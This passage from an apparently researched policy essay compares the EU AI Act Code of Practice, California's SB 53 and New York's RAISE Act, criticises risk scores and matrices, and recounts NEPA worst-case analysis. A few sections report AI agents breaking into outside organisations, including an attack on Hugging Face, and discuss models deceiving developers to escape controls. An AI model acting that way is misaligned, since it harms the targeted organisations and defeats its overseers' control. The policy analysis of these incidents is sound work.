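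The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* adds that the Commission can designate other models, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The amount of computing is convenient for regulators because a developer can estimate it before training begins. But it is only a rough guide to danger, since a smaller model with unusual skill in biology would fall below the threshold, and the duties would apply to it only if someone noticed the skill.

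### How the Code's assessment works

Article 55 leaves the method largely open. Most of the developers concerned follow the Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that the European Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts led the drafting of its part on systemic risk, the *Safety & Security Chapter*. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have to follow it, and warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years.

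A developer that signs the Code first writes a framework explaining how it will assess risks, who is responsible, and which safeguards it will need as its models become more capable. It then runs lighter tests at chosen points in a model's development and use, and goes through the full cycle at least once before placing the model on the market. The example in the last column is invented.

| Step | What the developer does | Example |
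|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Lists the systemic risks the model could pose, drawing on past incidents and similar models | Help with making biological weapons |
| Write scenarios | Describes how each risk could lead to harm | Someone without laboratory training uses the model to correct failed experiments |
| Evaluate the model | Tests what it can do and tends to do, including open-ended tests for surprises | Novices attempt a harmless stand-in task with and without the model |
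| Model the risk | Traces the path from the model to the harm | Staff work out how far missing knowledge, equipment and materials each hold an attacker back |
| Estimate | Judges probability and severity | "Unlikely" and "very high" |
| Compare | Applies its acceptance criteria with a safety margin | The test result falls inside the margin |
| Decide | Proceeds only if the risk is acceptable | The company delays release, adds safeguards and repeats the cycle |

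Every signatory must assess four risks, whatever else it finds:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that the model makes easier or more damaging
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

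The official's worry about weapons had no clear place on her own form, but it is the first of the four risks on the developer's list. Some critics dispute the choice of these four. A signatory must also look for other systemic risks, such as discrimination, threats to economic security and concentration of power.

For each of the four, the developer must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. Measuring capability is a sensible way to deal with missing base rates. Nobody knows how often people will attempt a biological attack with a model's help, but a developer can measure how much better novices do on a stand-in task with the model than without it. However, success at such a task may be a poor guide to what an attacker could do with real materials.

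The safety margin allows for errors in this measurement. Suppose a developer sets a tier at the point where 40% of novices complete the task with the model's help, and its testers measure 28%. The model might do better with skilled prompting or after an update, and users might get around its safeguards. If the developer sets a margin of 15 percentage points, any result above 25% counts as reaching the tier, so the model would need the safeguards that the framework requires there. The Code requires a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk" but gives no figure, so a developer in a hurry could choose 5 points and release the same model without those safeguards.

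The probability estimate can be equally imprecise. A developer may give a range of percentages or write "unlikely" in a risk matrix. The Code does refer to the precautionary principle for risks with poor data, and it requires developers to forecast when a future model will reach the next tier.

If the risks are unacceptable, the developer must not proceed until it has made them acceptable. It may have to restrict the model, withdraw it or never release it. Few of the deployer assessments link the finding to the decision so directly, and Article 27 has no such link. But the developer also decides what "acceptable" means, unless the regulator is prepared to challenge its definition.

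### What the developer has to report

The result goes into a Model Report for the Commission's AI Office. The developer describes the model, explains in detail why its risks are acceptable, and states the conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The report includes the results of all relevant tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each, so that officials can judge for themselves. The developer also includes any available reports from outside evaluators and describes the limits of its safeguards and its plans for improving the model over the next six months.

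The developer must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the office believes the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The developer doesn't need the office's approval to release the model. A Canadian benefits tool at Level IV needs the Treasury Board's approval, so it faces a stricter check before launch than the model it is built on would in Europe.

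After release, the developer must update the report when something undermines its reasoning, such as a serious incident, new tools for the model or a material change in how customers use it. It must usually update reports on its most capable models at least every six months. The developer will almost certainly know when it has changed a model, which a deployer's assessment could easily miss.

The public sees much less, since signatories publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary contains high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards, and signatories may remove commercial secrets and details that would weaken their safeguards. California requires more of its largest developers. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were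 involved. They can do this in a system card, the document developers commonly publish with a new model.

### Who signed, and what the Commission has enforced

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha among the first 26 signatories. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code restricts innovation. By summer 2026, most developers subject to the systemic-risk rules had signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

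A developer that doesn't sign the Code still has the legal duty, and under *Article 55* it must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Signing mainly makes compliance more predictable, because the Commission concentrates on whether a signatory keeps to the Code, as the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* explains. Meta could therefore face broader questions than Google about the same kind of risk, but would have more freedom in how to answer them.

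Until 2 August 2026 the Commission could only talk to developers about compliance. Since then it has been able to demand information and access to a model, require safeguards, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. In September a spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

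Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their agents had broken into outside organisations. Both companies had already voluntarily provided documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient.

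These cases may show how early in a model's life the law applies. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI never intended to release the research model mostly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Lawyers cited by Constantin think the exemption leaves the Commission without authority over such testing.

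On the other side, Article 55 expressly mentions development, and signatories agreed that their frameworks would take account of models they are developing or using. Under the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a developer that builds a model into its own system and puts that system into service can sometimes avoid the rules if the use is purely internal, but not if the model poses systemic risk. But an evaluation may not count as putting a system into service, so this argument is weaker for the Hugging Face attack than for a company that uses an unreleased model to write its code every day.

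### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California and New York also place the duty on developers, but define catastrophe more precisely. Governor Newsom signed California's law in September 2025 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, then approved amendments in March 2026 that brought it much closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York thresholds below come from Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, which analysed the amendments before they became law.

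| | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | New York's amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumption above 10^25 operations; the Commission can add others | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Developers with the fullest duties | All providers of these models, with some relief for smaller firms | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
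| Threshold for catastrophe | No fixed figure | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | The same as California's |
| Main documents | Framework and Model Report for the AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Public framework and a transparency report for each new model | Public safety framework |
| Internal use | Part of the framework, but the research exemption is in dispute | Confidential summaries for the state, normally every three months | Confidential risk assessments for the state |

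California's threshold of 50 people is far below the scale of a pandemic, so it usefully covers disasters that society has some experience of. But the deaths or damage must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Smaller harms that gradually weakened a society would not count, even if they eventually did more damage. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", so the law doesn't cover every imaginable catastrophe.

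The law handles marginal risk more carefully than most deployer assessments do. A developer can disregard information that its model produces only if the public can already get it in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A company therefore cannot disregard dangerous advice from its own model because a competitor's model gives the same advice. Without this condition, each developer could treat its own contribution as negligible, just as each of 10,000 offices can.

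California regulates internal use of AI models more than its definition of deployment might suggest. A large developer's framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The developer also sends summaries of its internal-use assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but these are exempt from public records requests. New York also exempts its equivalent reports, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Keeping these documents secret may protect security, but it prevents outside researchers from checking whether a company took its early warnings seriously.

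The Hugging Face attack exposed a gap between assessing a risk and reporting an incident. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state did not consider the attack serious enough to require reporting under SB 53. Most reportable incidents under the law involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophe. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happened outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour. Whether the attack met those conditions is arguable.

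The Code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days even if nobody is hurt, which is a lower threshold than California's. This is the better rule for unlikely disasters because a near miss that injures nobody may be the only evidence anyone gets beforehand, and under California's rule the state may never hear about it.

### Audits and the threat of federal pre-emption

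Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires independent audits, under SB 315, which it enacted in mid-2026. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits do not begin until 2028 because few organisations can yet carry them out.

California may follow. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes a new system of voluntary audits and a September 2026 order in which Governor Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification, embedded auditors and kill switches. The state's attorney general and a state senator have since introduced a bill to strengthen the rules and slow AI development, according to CBS News (*California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*).

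Federal law could override these state laws. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warned in August that the states might face challenges under a presidential executive order or the White House's national policy framework for AI. SB 53 was still in force in November. The Trahan-Obernolte draft bill in Congress would replace the state laws with a single federal framework, but the GW Regulatory Studies Center describes it as adopting the states' approach. If a version passed, developers might keep much the same duties under a different regulator.

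### Whether developers can assess themselves

Supporters of this approach know that the developer is judging its own product. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policies. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government checks their claims. The paper adds that California still needs more capable evaluators and better information about serious incidents.

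Under the EU GPAI Code of Practice, the people who check a model are meant to be separate from those who profit from it. A company can meet this commitment by making a head of research or product responsible for the risks, and having another executive who runs neither research nor product monitor how well that person manages them. Internal auditors report to a board committee. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) compares this arrangement with good practice in other safety-critical industries and turns it into a checklist.

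OpenAI had signed the Code by August 2025, but its teams still failed to connect the early signs of the Hugging Face attack. This failure is a good reason to want an outsider who can compare what different teams know. It doesn't show that self-assessment is useless, since a benefits office could not have noticed the problem.

The Code normally requires a developer to involve independent evaluators before release or justify their absence. After release, the developer must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These terms are fairly generous to evaluators, but the developer still publishes the criteria for choosing them.

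The regulator needs its own experts to challenge a Model Report. The experts who led the Code's drafting wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and worried that nobody there had the job of following the latest developments in AI. The European Commission has since gained a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Panel members can advise on difficult questions, but they cannot replace full-time staff who read the reports and rerun the tests.

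Some developers fall below the thresholds. Under California's law, a start-up with revenue of $400 million that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to publish basic information, such as the model's intended uses, but would not have to publish a summary of its catastrophic risks. A company that trained a model using 3 × 10^25 operations would have no duties under SB 53, although the EU would presume that the model posed systemic risk. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state might then need another law. For now, a deployer that chooses a cheaper model from a smaller company may get less information about the model's dangers.

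### What reaches the deployer

The division of labour works only if each side shares its findings with the other. All developers of general-purpose models in the EU must give certain technical information to companies that build systems on those models. In the official's case, that company is the software firm. She would see whatever the firm chose to pass on, along with any public summary.

That summary may leave out the part of the Model Report most useful to her. A developer has to explain how it assumes customers will use the model, and under what conditions the model's risks would stop being acceptable. If the developer assumed that a person would approve every payment, but the benefits office let the tool release payments by itself, the developer's conclusion might no longer apply, and neither the office nor the developer would necessarily realise it. This mismatch could be dangerous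 even if both assessments were done honestly and competently.

Developers also need information from deployers. The Code treats access to critical infrastructure and the number of business users as possible sources of systemic risk, but a developer that sells through software firms may not know which customers run a benefits system or a water plant. Signatories must tell customers and users about any channels for reporting serious incidents. The AI Office has a separate channel for companies that build on a model and suspect its developer of breaking the rules. Neither arrangement gives the developer regular information about the permissions deployers have granted.

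Developers could fix part of this without revealing anything that would help an attacker. They could publish the conditions their safety case depends on, in terms a deployer can check, such as "a person approves every payment" or "the model cannot reach the open internet". The official could then check her tool against that list, and tell the software firm and the developer if the office had broken any condition.

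## How scores and matrices treat rare, irreversible and lasting harm

A benefits office and a model developer both have to turn descriptions of harm into a form other people can compare, such as a point total or a rank. Canada's questionnaire adds up points, while many other methods use a risk matrix, a table that ranks risks by combining a likelihood category with a severity category. For different reasons, both approaches can make a rare, permanent disaster look smaller than it is, even when the assessor has described it accurately.

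### Adding up the points

On the Canadian questionnaire, a project that scored every impact point and no points in other areas would reach only Level II, or "moderate impact" in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's table of levels. The other areas together are worth 117 of the 169 risk points, or 69%, which is Level III, so in principle a project with no impact points could get a higher level than one with all of them.

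Real projects fall between these extremes. Almost any federal tool uses some personal data and connects to another system, so it scores points for data regardless of its effect on people. In the published assessments, even the mildest answer about an impact adds one point. Serious decisions also tend to involve sensitive data and vulnerable clients, so scores in the different areas usually rise together. Still, the extreme case shows that severe harm alone cannot raise a project to Level III, where a human must make the final decision.

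The published forms allow a more realistic test, because they list the points for each answer. In the Government of Canada's assessments, the Employment Insurance workload tool scored 30, with 18 points for data and only 9 for impact, and the immigration department's tool for sorting work permit applications scored 52, with 22 for data and 20 for impact. But 12 of those 20 impact points were for how the tool works, including four because one part of the department had developed it and another was using it. Only eight were for what the decisions do to people. The department also answered that the stakes of the decisions were very high, which added four points, the same number as for connecting to another IT system.

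### What permanence is worth

Two questions in the impact area are about permanence. The answer options below use the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2025 wording. The points come from assessments made with version 0.10.0 of the tool. Those assessments show only the first two values in each column, so the last two are inferred.

| Points | Are the impacts reversible? | How long do they last? |
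|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reversible | Most likely brief |
| 2 | Likely reversible | Months, with some lingering longer |
| 3 (inferred) | Difficult to reverse | Can last years |
| 4 (inferred) | Irreversible | Most are perpetual |

This inference is consistent with the totals. The 2024 tool page from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat gives the impact area a maximum of 42 points. In the published forms, three yes-or-no questions account for 10 of those points. That leaves 32 points for the eight other scored questions (the type of automation, reversibility, duration and five ratings of impact), or four each.

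Changing both answers from best to worst, from fully reversible and brief to irreversible and perpetual, therefore adds six points. That was 4.8% of the 126 points available in 2024. If the weights have stayed the same, it is 3.6% of today's 169 points and about a seventh of the width of a level, which is now about 42 points.

The table applies these weights to the Employment Insurance tool and then makes its answers worse. Only the first row is real.

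| Answers | Points out of 126 | Share | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool as published | 30 | 24% | I |
| The same, but irreversible and perpetual | 36 | 29% | II |
| Also "very high" on all five impact ratings | 51 | 40% | II |
| Also very high stakes, vulnerable clients and intense public scrutiny | 61 | 48% | II |
| Every other question at its maximum, but all impacts minimal, reversible and brief | 105 | 83% | IV |

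The fourth row is the most worrying. An office could report that a system's effects on people's rights, dignity, health and income and on the environment were very high, irreversible and perpetual, that its clients were vulnerable and that the stakes were very high, and the system would still be rated Level II. Under version 0.10.0, a system at that level could make decisions without direct human involvement and needed no approval to operate. The last row is much less plausible, since a project with very high stakes is unlikely to have minimal effects on everyone, but it shows that a project can reach the top level without its department reporting any serious or lasting harm.

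The same weights apply to systems with very different purposes. Agencies that have used the process include the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, according to *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024). Permanence probably matters more for a police investigation than for a pay query, but it carries the same points in both cases.

Adding is also wrong for duration, because duration multiplies harm, while the form adds three points for it at most. Suppose an error costs a claimant $500 a month. If the office corrects it after two months, she has lost $1,000. If nobody corrects it and she lives another 30 years, she loses $180,000, or 180 times as much.

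The 15% deduction for documented mitigation measures can also cancel those points, because it exceeds six points for any project with a raw score above 40. According to Public Services and Procurement Canada, the federal pay assistant prototype had a raw score of 54, which its mitigation measures reduced to 46. That eight-point deduction was larger than the full difference in score between a brief, reversible effect and a permanent one.

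### From "will" to "could"

The wording of the questions affects how rare harms are treated as much as the points do. In version 0.10.0, an office reported what a decision's impacts "will likely be". The later change to "could" made it easier to record an unlikely disaster.

The answer options for duration still account poorly for rare, permanent harm. The mildest is that impacts are "most likely to be brief", and the most serious is that "most impacts are perpetual". If a tool had a one-in-a-million chance of causing permanent harm and otherwise caused only short delays, the mildest answer would be literally true and the most serious one false. Only the third option, that impacts "can last years", covers a remote possibility.

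Offices seem to answer with the typical case in mind. The immigration department explained that refused applicants have 90 days to reapply and can go to court, and that the impact of "most refusals" is not perpetual. It added that its tools can only approve eligibility, not refuse anyone. These are fair reasons for a low score, but an explanation about most refusals leaves out the applicant who misses the deadline, loses a job and has to leave the country. A catastrophe is much further from the typical case than that.

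Permanence once had a larger role in the official definitions. Under the 2023 directive from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, Level I decisions "will often lead to" impacts that are reversible and brief. Level II impacts are likely reversible and short-term, Level III impacts can be difficult to reverse and are ongoing, and Level IV impacts are irreversible and perpetual. The 2024 tool page described reversibility and expected duration as the criteria that distinguish the levels.

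The November 2024 draft by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat made permanence part of a longer description, in which each level also depended on the context, including the clients and the technology, and on the sensitivity of the data. The current tool page similarly says that levels "also vary" with duration and reversibility. The new wording gives permanence less prominence but describes the scoring more accurately, because permanence, worth six points out of 126, never distinguished one level from another.

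### Multiplying ranks in a matrix

A matrix at least includes likelihood, which the Canadian total leaves out. In a common version, the assessor ranks likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies the ranks.

In the invented example below, each step up in rank is a tenfold increase in likelihood or severity. Likelihood runs from rank 1, a chance of about 1 in 10,000 a year or less, to rank 5, near certainty. Severity runs from rank 1, about $10,000 of damage, to rank 5, $100 million or more. The example counts all harm in money to keep the arithmetic simple, but it isn't meant as a way to price deaths.

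| Hazard | Chance in a year | Damage | Ranks multiplied | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | Almost certain | $100,000 | 5 × 2 = 10 | $100,000 |
| Payment fault | 1 in 100 | $1 million | 3 × 3 = 9 | $10,000 |
| Large data centre fire | 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | 1 × 5 = 5 | $10,000 |
| Catastrophe | 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 trillion | 1 × 5 = 5 | $1,000,000 |

The catastrophe has ten times the expected damage of the late payments but half their score. An office that dealt with the highest scores first would leave the catastrophe until last, together with the fire, which has a hundredth of the catastrophe's expected damage.

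Two separate flaws produce this result. The first is multiplying the ranks. The payment fault scores 9 and the fire 5, although their expected damage is the same. When each step in rank stands for a factor of ten, the ranks are logarithms, so they should be added, which gives both hazards a score of 6. Multiplying them gives hazards in the middle of both scales higher scores than hazards with the same expected damage that are extreme on one.

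The second fault is that the top severity category has no upper limit, so $100 million and $1 trillion get the same rank. The lowest likelihood category has no lower limit, so a chance of one in a million gets the same rank as one in 10,000, which has the opposite effect. In this example, the matrix understates the catastrophe's severity relative to the fire by a factor of 10,000 and overstates its relative likelihood by a factor of 100, so overall it understates the risk by a factor of 100. If the disaster were smaller or less likely, the matrix could overstate the risk instead.

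Developers can run into the same problem, because the EU's Code of Practice lets them estimate systemic risk with a matrix. One of the European Commission's examples uses ranges of probability in percent and of damage in euros. This is better than using words such as "unlikely" and "high", but only if the top damage range doesn't group very different disasters together.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, studied these tables mathematically and found problems beyond badly chosen categories. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. It can give identical ratings to risks of very different sizes, and higher ratings to smaller risks. Its categories are also a poor basis for allocating money, because they don't show what each precaution costs or how much risk it would remove.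 Two careful people can also put the same hazard in different cells, because they have to judge whether an uncertain consequence is "serious" or "severe".

Cox found that a risk matrix can do worse than choosing at random when severe hazards are rare and frequent hazards are mild. In his illustration, likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, with everything below 0.5 counted as low, and the two always add up to 0.75. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 gets a low rating because both values are low, although its expected harm is 0.14. One with a likelihood of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 gets a medium rating, although its expected harm is only 0.065. Every hazard rated low here has an expected harm at least as large as that of every hazard rated medium. A benefits office's risks have roughly the same pattern, with many small errors and a few unlikely disasters.

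These arithmetical results show how a matrix can distort a ranking when the true numbers exist. They do not show that organisations with matrices make worse decisions than organisations without them. An office that has no numbers may still benefit from discussing which cell to choose. Cox recommended using matrices cautiously and explaining the judgements behind them.

### Permanence in other rules

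The EU AI Act's strictest rule on reversibility is in Article 7(2), which deployers never use. When the Commission considers adding a use to the list of high-risk systems, it must take into account how easily the outcome can be corrected or reversed. Outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible. Under that rule, the immigration department could not call a harmful refusal easy to reverse just because the applicant may apply again.

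The fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 has no similar criterion. The agency states how long it will use the system but not how long the harm would last, so an official can stress permanence only in her description of the risks. By contrast, the Act's definition of a serious incident covers a disruption of critical infrastructure only if it is both serious and irreversible. This excludes most blackouts, because engineers nearly always get a power grid running again. A blackout that killed people would still qualify because of the deaths.

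HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method, includes ratings for reversibility and duration. But assessors could exclude a permanent harm at the early sorting stage because it looks unlikely, before they rate its permanence.

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) handle the order of these steps better. A company judges the severity of an impact by its scale, its scope and its "irremediable character". The UN human rights office's interpretive guide, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), explains irremediability as the limits on restoring people to a situation at least as good as before. If a company cannot address everything at once, it starts with the most severe impacts and those that delay would make irremediable. Severity counts for more than probability, so a company could not rank a possible mass death below frequent late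 payments merely because it was unlikely. But the principles set no probability below which a company could stop, so one that followed them literally might spend its whole budget on one remote disaster.

The Code of Practice lists "Difficult or impossible to reverse" as one of six contributing characteristics of systemic risk. This characteristic covers permanent changes and persistent ones that would take extraordinary effort, resources or time to remedy. The other five include how fast a harm would arrive and whether it could set off further harms. A developer considers these characteristics when deciding which risks to include on its list. The characteristics make little difference for weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation, which are on the list anyway, but they matter more for a risk like concentration of power, which a developer might otherwise leave out.

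Once a risk is on the list, the Code sets no specific requirements for permanent harm. A developer could reasonably read the rule that safety margins must be "appropriate" as requiring a wider margin for irreversible harm, because mistakes about reversible harm can be corrected afterwards, but the Code leaves that conclusion to the developer.

### Permanent for a person, permanent for a society

Most of these criteria do not distinguish between harm that one person can't recover from and harm that a society can't recover from. If a claimant dies because the office stopped her payments, the harm is irreversible and perpetual for her, and the official should give the highest answer to both Canadian questions. The official would give the same two answers if a million people died.

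Nothing else on the form makes up for this. The office rates health effects on "individuals", with "very high impact" as the maximum. It also reports what proportion of its clients the system will cover, in bands from "0 to 25%" up to "100%". A tool that handles all 200 clients of a small grants programme would be in the top band, while one that handles two million of ten million pensioners would be in the lowest.

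Although death is irreversible for each victim, a society can recover from a large number of deaths, as countries have after wars and pandemics that killed millions. California's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, whether or not society could recover. Kasirzadeh's definition of existential risk does depend on recovery, because it covers extinction and declines that humanity could not reverse.

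A society can also lose something permanently even when no individual suffers permanent harm. Suppose, as a small-scale example of gradual catastrophe, that every benefits office in a country replaces its caseworkers with similar tools. The caseworkers find other jobs and most claimants get the right amount. After 15 years, nobody remembers how to decide a difficult disability claim without the tool, and the offices have thrown away the training material. In the first few years, each office could honestly have reported that the effects were reversible, because it could still have gone back to caseworkers.

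An assessment would therefore need at least two answers about recovery where the Canadian form has one. One would cover whether the people harmed could recover, and the other whether the institutions and services around them could. The official can answer both reasonably well for her own tool. She can find out whether her office still has enough trained staff to work without the tool, and the 2025 questionnaire already includes a question on whether a non-automated alternative is planned for a long outage.

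### An override for irreversible mass harm

The most direct fix would be to assign Level IV to any project that could irreversibly harm a large number of people, whatever its total score, instead of adding points for permanence. The project with 61 points in the earlier table would then need the Treasury Board's approval and two outside experts, if it could harm enough people.

The word "could" makes the override too broad, because any tool built on a general-purpose model could conceivably play some part in a disaster. If each of the roughly 97 institutions under the Canadian directive had ten such tools, ministers would receive about 970 cases, including assistants that look up holiday entitlements. Ministers would soon approve cases without reading them, or officials would learn to answer "no". The override also depends on someone recognising the danger, because an office that doesn't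 know the answer chooses the option with the lowest score.

Cox's work provides a more principled objection to overrides. The lowest likelihood category in a matrix includes chances very close to zero, so expected harm in that category can be close to zero even when the harm is severe. A matrix consistent with expected harm therefore can't give its top rating to any cell in that category. An override does, which puts a one-in-a-billion disaster above a harm that will certainly kill ten people this year.

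That would be a serious mistake in a ranking of what to spend money on, but it is less serious in a rule about who has to review a project, because a second review costs far less than a precaution. The rule would still need limits. It could apply only when the harm would come through the project's own permissions or connections, and only above a stated number of deaths. A tool that can stop payments to 400,000 households would then move to a higher level of review, while one that drafts letters would not. A stranger's misuse of the same model would not trigger the rule.

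### Logarithmic severity scales

A second repair would extend the scale with no upper limit, each new rank standing for ten times as much harm as the one before. The assessor would then add the ranks for likelihood and severity. In the matrix example, the late payments would score 7, the payment fault and the fire 6 each, and the catastrophe 8, which is the correct order.

The result depends heavily on a probability that may be little more than a guess. If the catastrophe's true chance were 1 in 100 million, its score would fall from 8 to 6, level with the fire. If it were 1 in 10,000, the score would rise to 10. An honest assessor might have to give a range of 6 to 10, which would place the catastrophe anywhere from joint last to far ahead of everything else. Readers may also misunderstand the scores, because 8 looks only slightly worse than 7 but represents ten times as much harm.

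A logarithmic scale would barely help the Canadian questionnaire. Suppose one death earned one point, ten deaths two points, and so on. A million deaths would earn seven points, only six more than one death. Those six points are 3.6% of the 169 available, the same share that permanence has now. Logarithms help when an assessor combines severity with likelihood, but in a total that also includes points for data formats and trade secrets, they further reduce the weight of the largest harms. The scale is therefore more useful to developers, who at least have test results on which to base an estimate.

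### Reporting the worst case separately

The third repair keeps the total score and adds a sentence describing the worst case. The official's form might read: "Level II. Worst case: the tool stops all payments for a month; some claimants could die; staff could restore payments within three days if the manual system works." Points for good record-keeping could not offset this sentence, and she could write it without inventing a probability.

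But a worst case has no natural limit, so one official will write that the model might end civilisation and another will describe an ordinary error. The worst case in the Employment Insurance assessment is an ordinary error, in which the tool classifies a claim as having no change when the claimant was due a higher rate. This error is harmful and probably common, since the tool identifies claims with no change correctly only 90% of the time. A worse case would be a fault that misclassified tens of thousands of claims in the same way before anyone noticed.

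The office could narrow the range of harms by explaining how its own tool could cause the harm and what would happen if the same error affected every client at once. This would always rule out a single wrong claim and would usually rule out the end of civilisation. However, text box answers on the Canadian form don't affect the impact level, so someone with the power to delay the project would have to sign the explanation and state in writing why the office should go ahead anyway.

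## What American environmental law did with unlikely catastrophes

Between 1979 and 1986, American federal agencies had to write worst-case descriptions of this kind. If an agency lacked important information about how badly a project could damage the environment, it had to describe the worst case and indicate how likely it was before going ahead. This requirement came under the National Environmental Policy Act, from which algorithmic impact assessments descend. Agencies, courts and environmental groups fought over the requirement for a decade, so it is a test of whether an impact assessment can handle tail risks.

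### The 1978 rule

The Act gives agencies little guidance on environmental effects that nobody understands. In 1977 President Carter ordered the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House body that oversees the Act, to write binding regulations. CEQ issued them in November 1978, and they took effect for most agencies in July 1979.

An agency had to disclose any gap it found in its information, and had to obtain the missing information if it was essential to a choice between alternatives and the cost was not "exorbitant". If the cost was exorbitant, or nobody knew how to find the answer, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm. If it still wanted to proceed, it had to analyse the worst case and state how probable or improbable it was. CEQ added the word "improbability" because some commenters feared that readers would give remote disasters too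 much weight.

*Worst Case Analysis* (Masterman, 1989) describes an example from CEQ. If an agency did not know how many young fish a plant would draw in with its cooling water, it had to consider a range of outcomes, from the possible loss of the whole fishery to likelier and less drastic ones.

### A supertanker in Galveston Bay

The Fifth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to interpret the rule, in *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983). A city-owned port utility and a private company wanted to deepen the channels at Galveston, Texas, and build a terminal for supertankers of up to 320,000 tons. Tankers averaging 50,000 tons already made more than 2,000 trips a year through the bay. Almost all of the state's commercial fishing depended on fish that spent part of their lives there.

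The Army Corps of Engineers, which issued the permits, had modelled an average oil spill over 24 hours. It concluded from this that even a substantial spill would have only a minor effect on the bay as a whole. The trial judge noticed that the model was too limited to support such a broad conclusion, but he approved the impact statement because he thought a worst-case analysis would add nothing. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, appealed. It wanted the Corps to analyse what would happen if a supertanker lost its entire cargo in the bay.

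The appeals court agreed with the Sierra Club. Both sides accepted that a total loss could happen and that nobody could model such a spill beyond the first day. The Corps argued that the disaster was too remote to include, but the court replied that the rule dealt with remoteness by requiring the probability of the worst case to be stated alongside it. The officer deciding on the permits could then decide how much weight the disaster deserved. Under this rule the analysis comes before the weighing, and HUDERIA's early sorting stage reverses that order.

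The court also allowed some speculation. The analysis had to start from facts, such as the known tides and currents in the bay, but projections from those facts did not have to meet the scientific standard of the rest of the statement. Once the Corps had described the disaster, it could still issue the permits.

### The fight over speculation

In August 1983 CEQ proposed guidance that would narrow its own rule by having agencies analyse a worst case only if the harm crossed an initial threshold of probability. Yost (1983), who had led the drafting of the regulations as CEQ's general counsel, objected in *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis* that the threshold would exclude the cases the rule was for. He pointed out that agencies need the analysis when a catastrophe is improbable, as with a dam near an earthquake fault. They hardly need it to reject a nuclear plant with a 60% chance of melting down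 within ten years, because nobody would build one.

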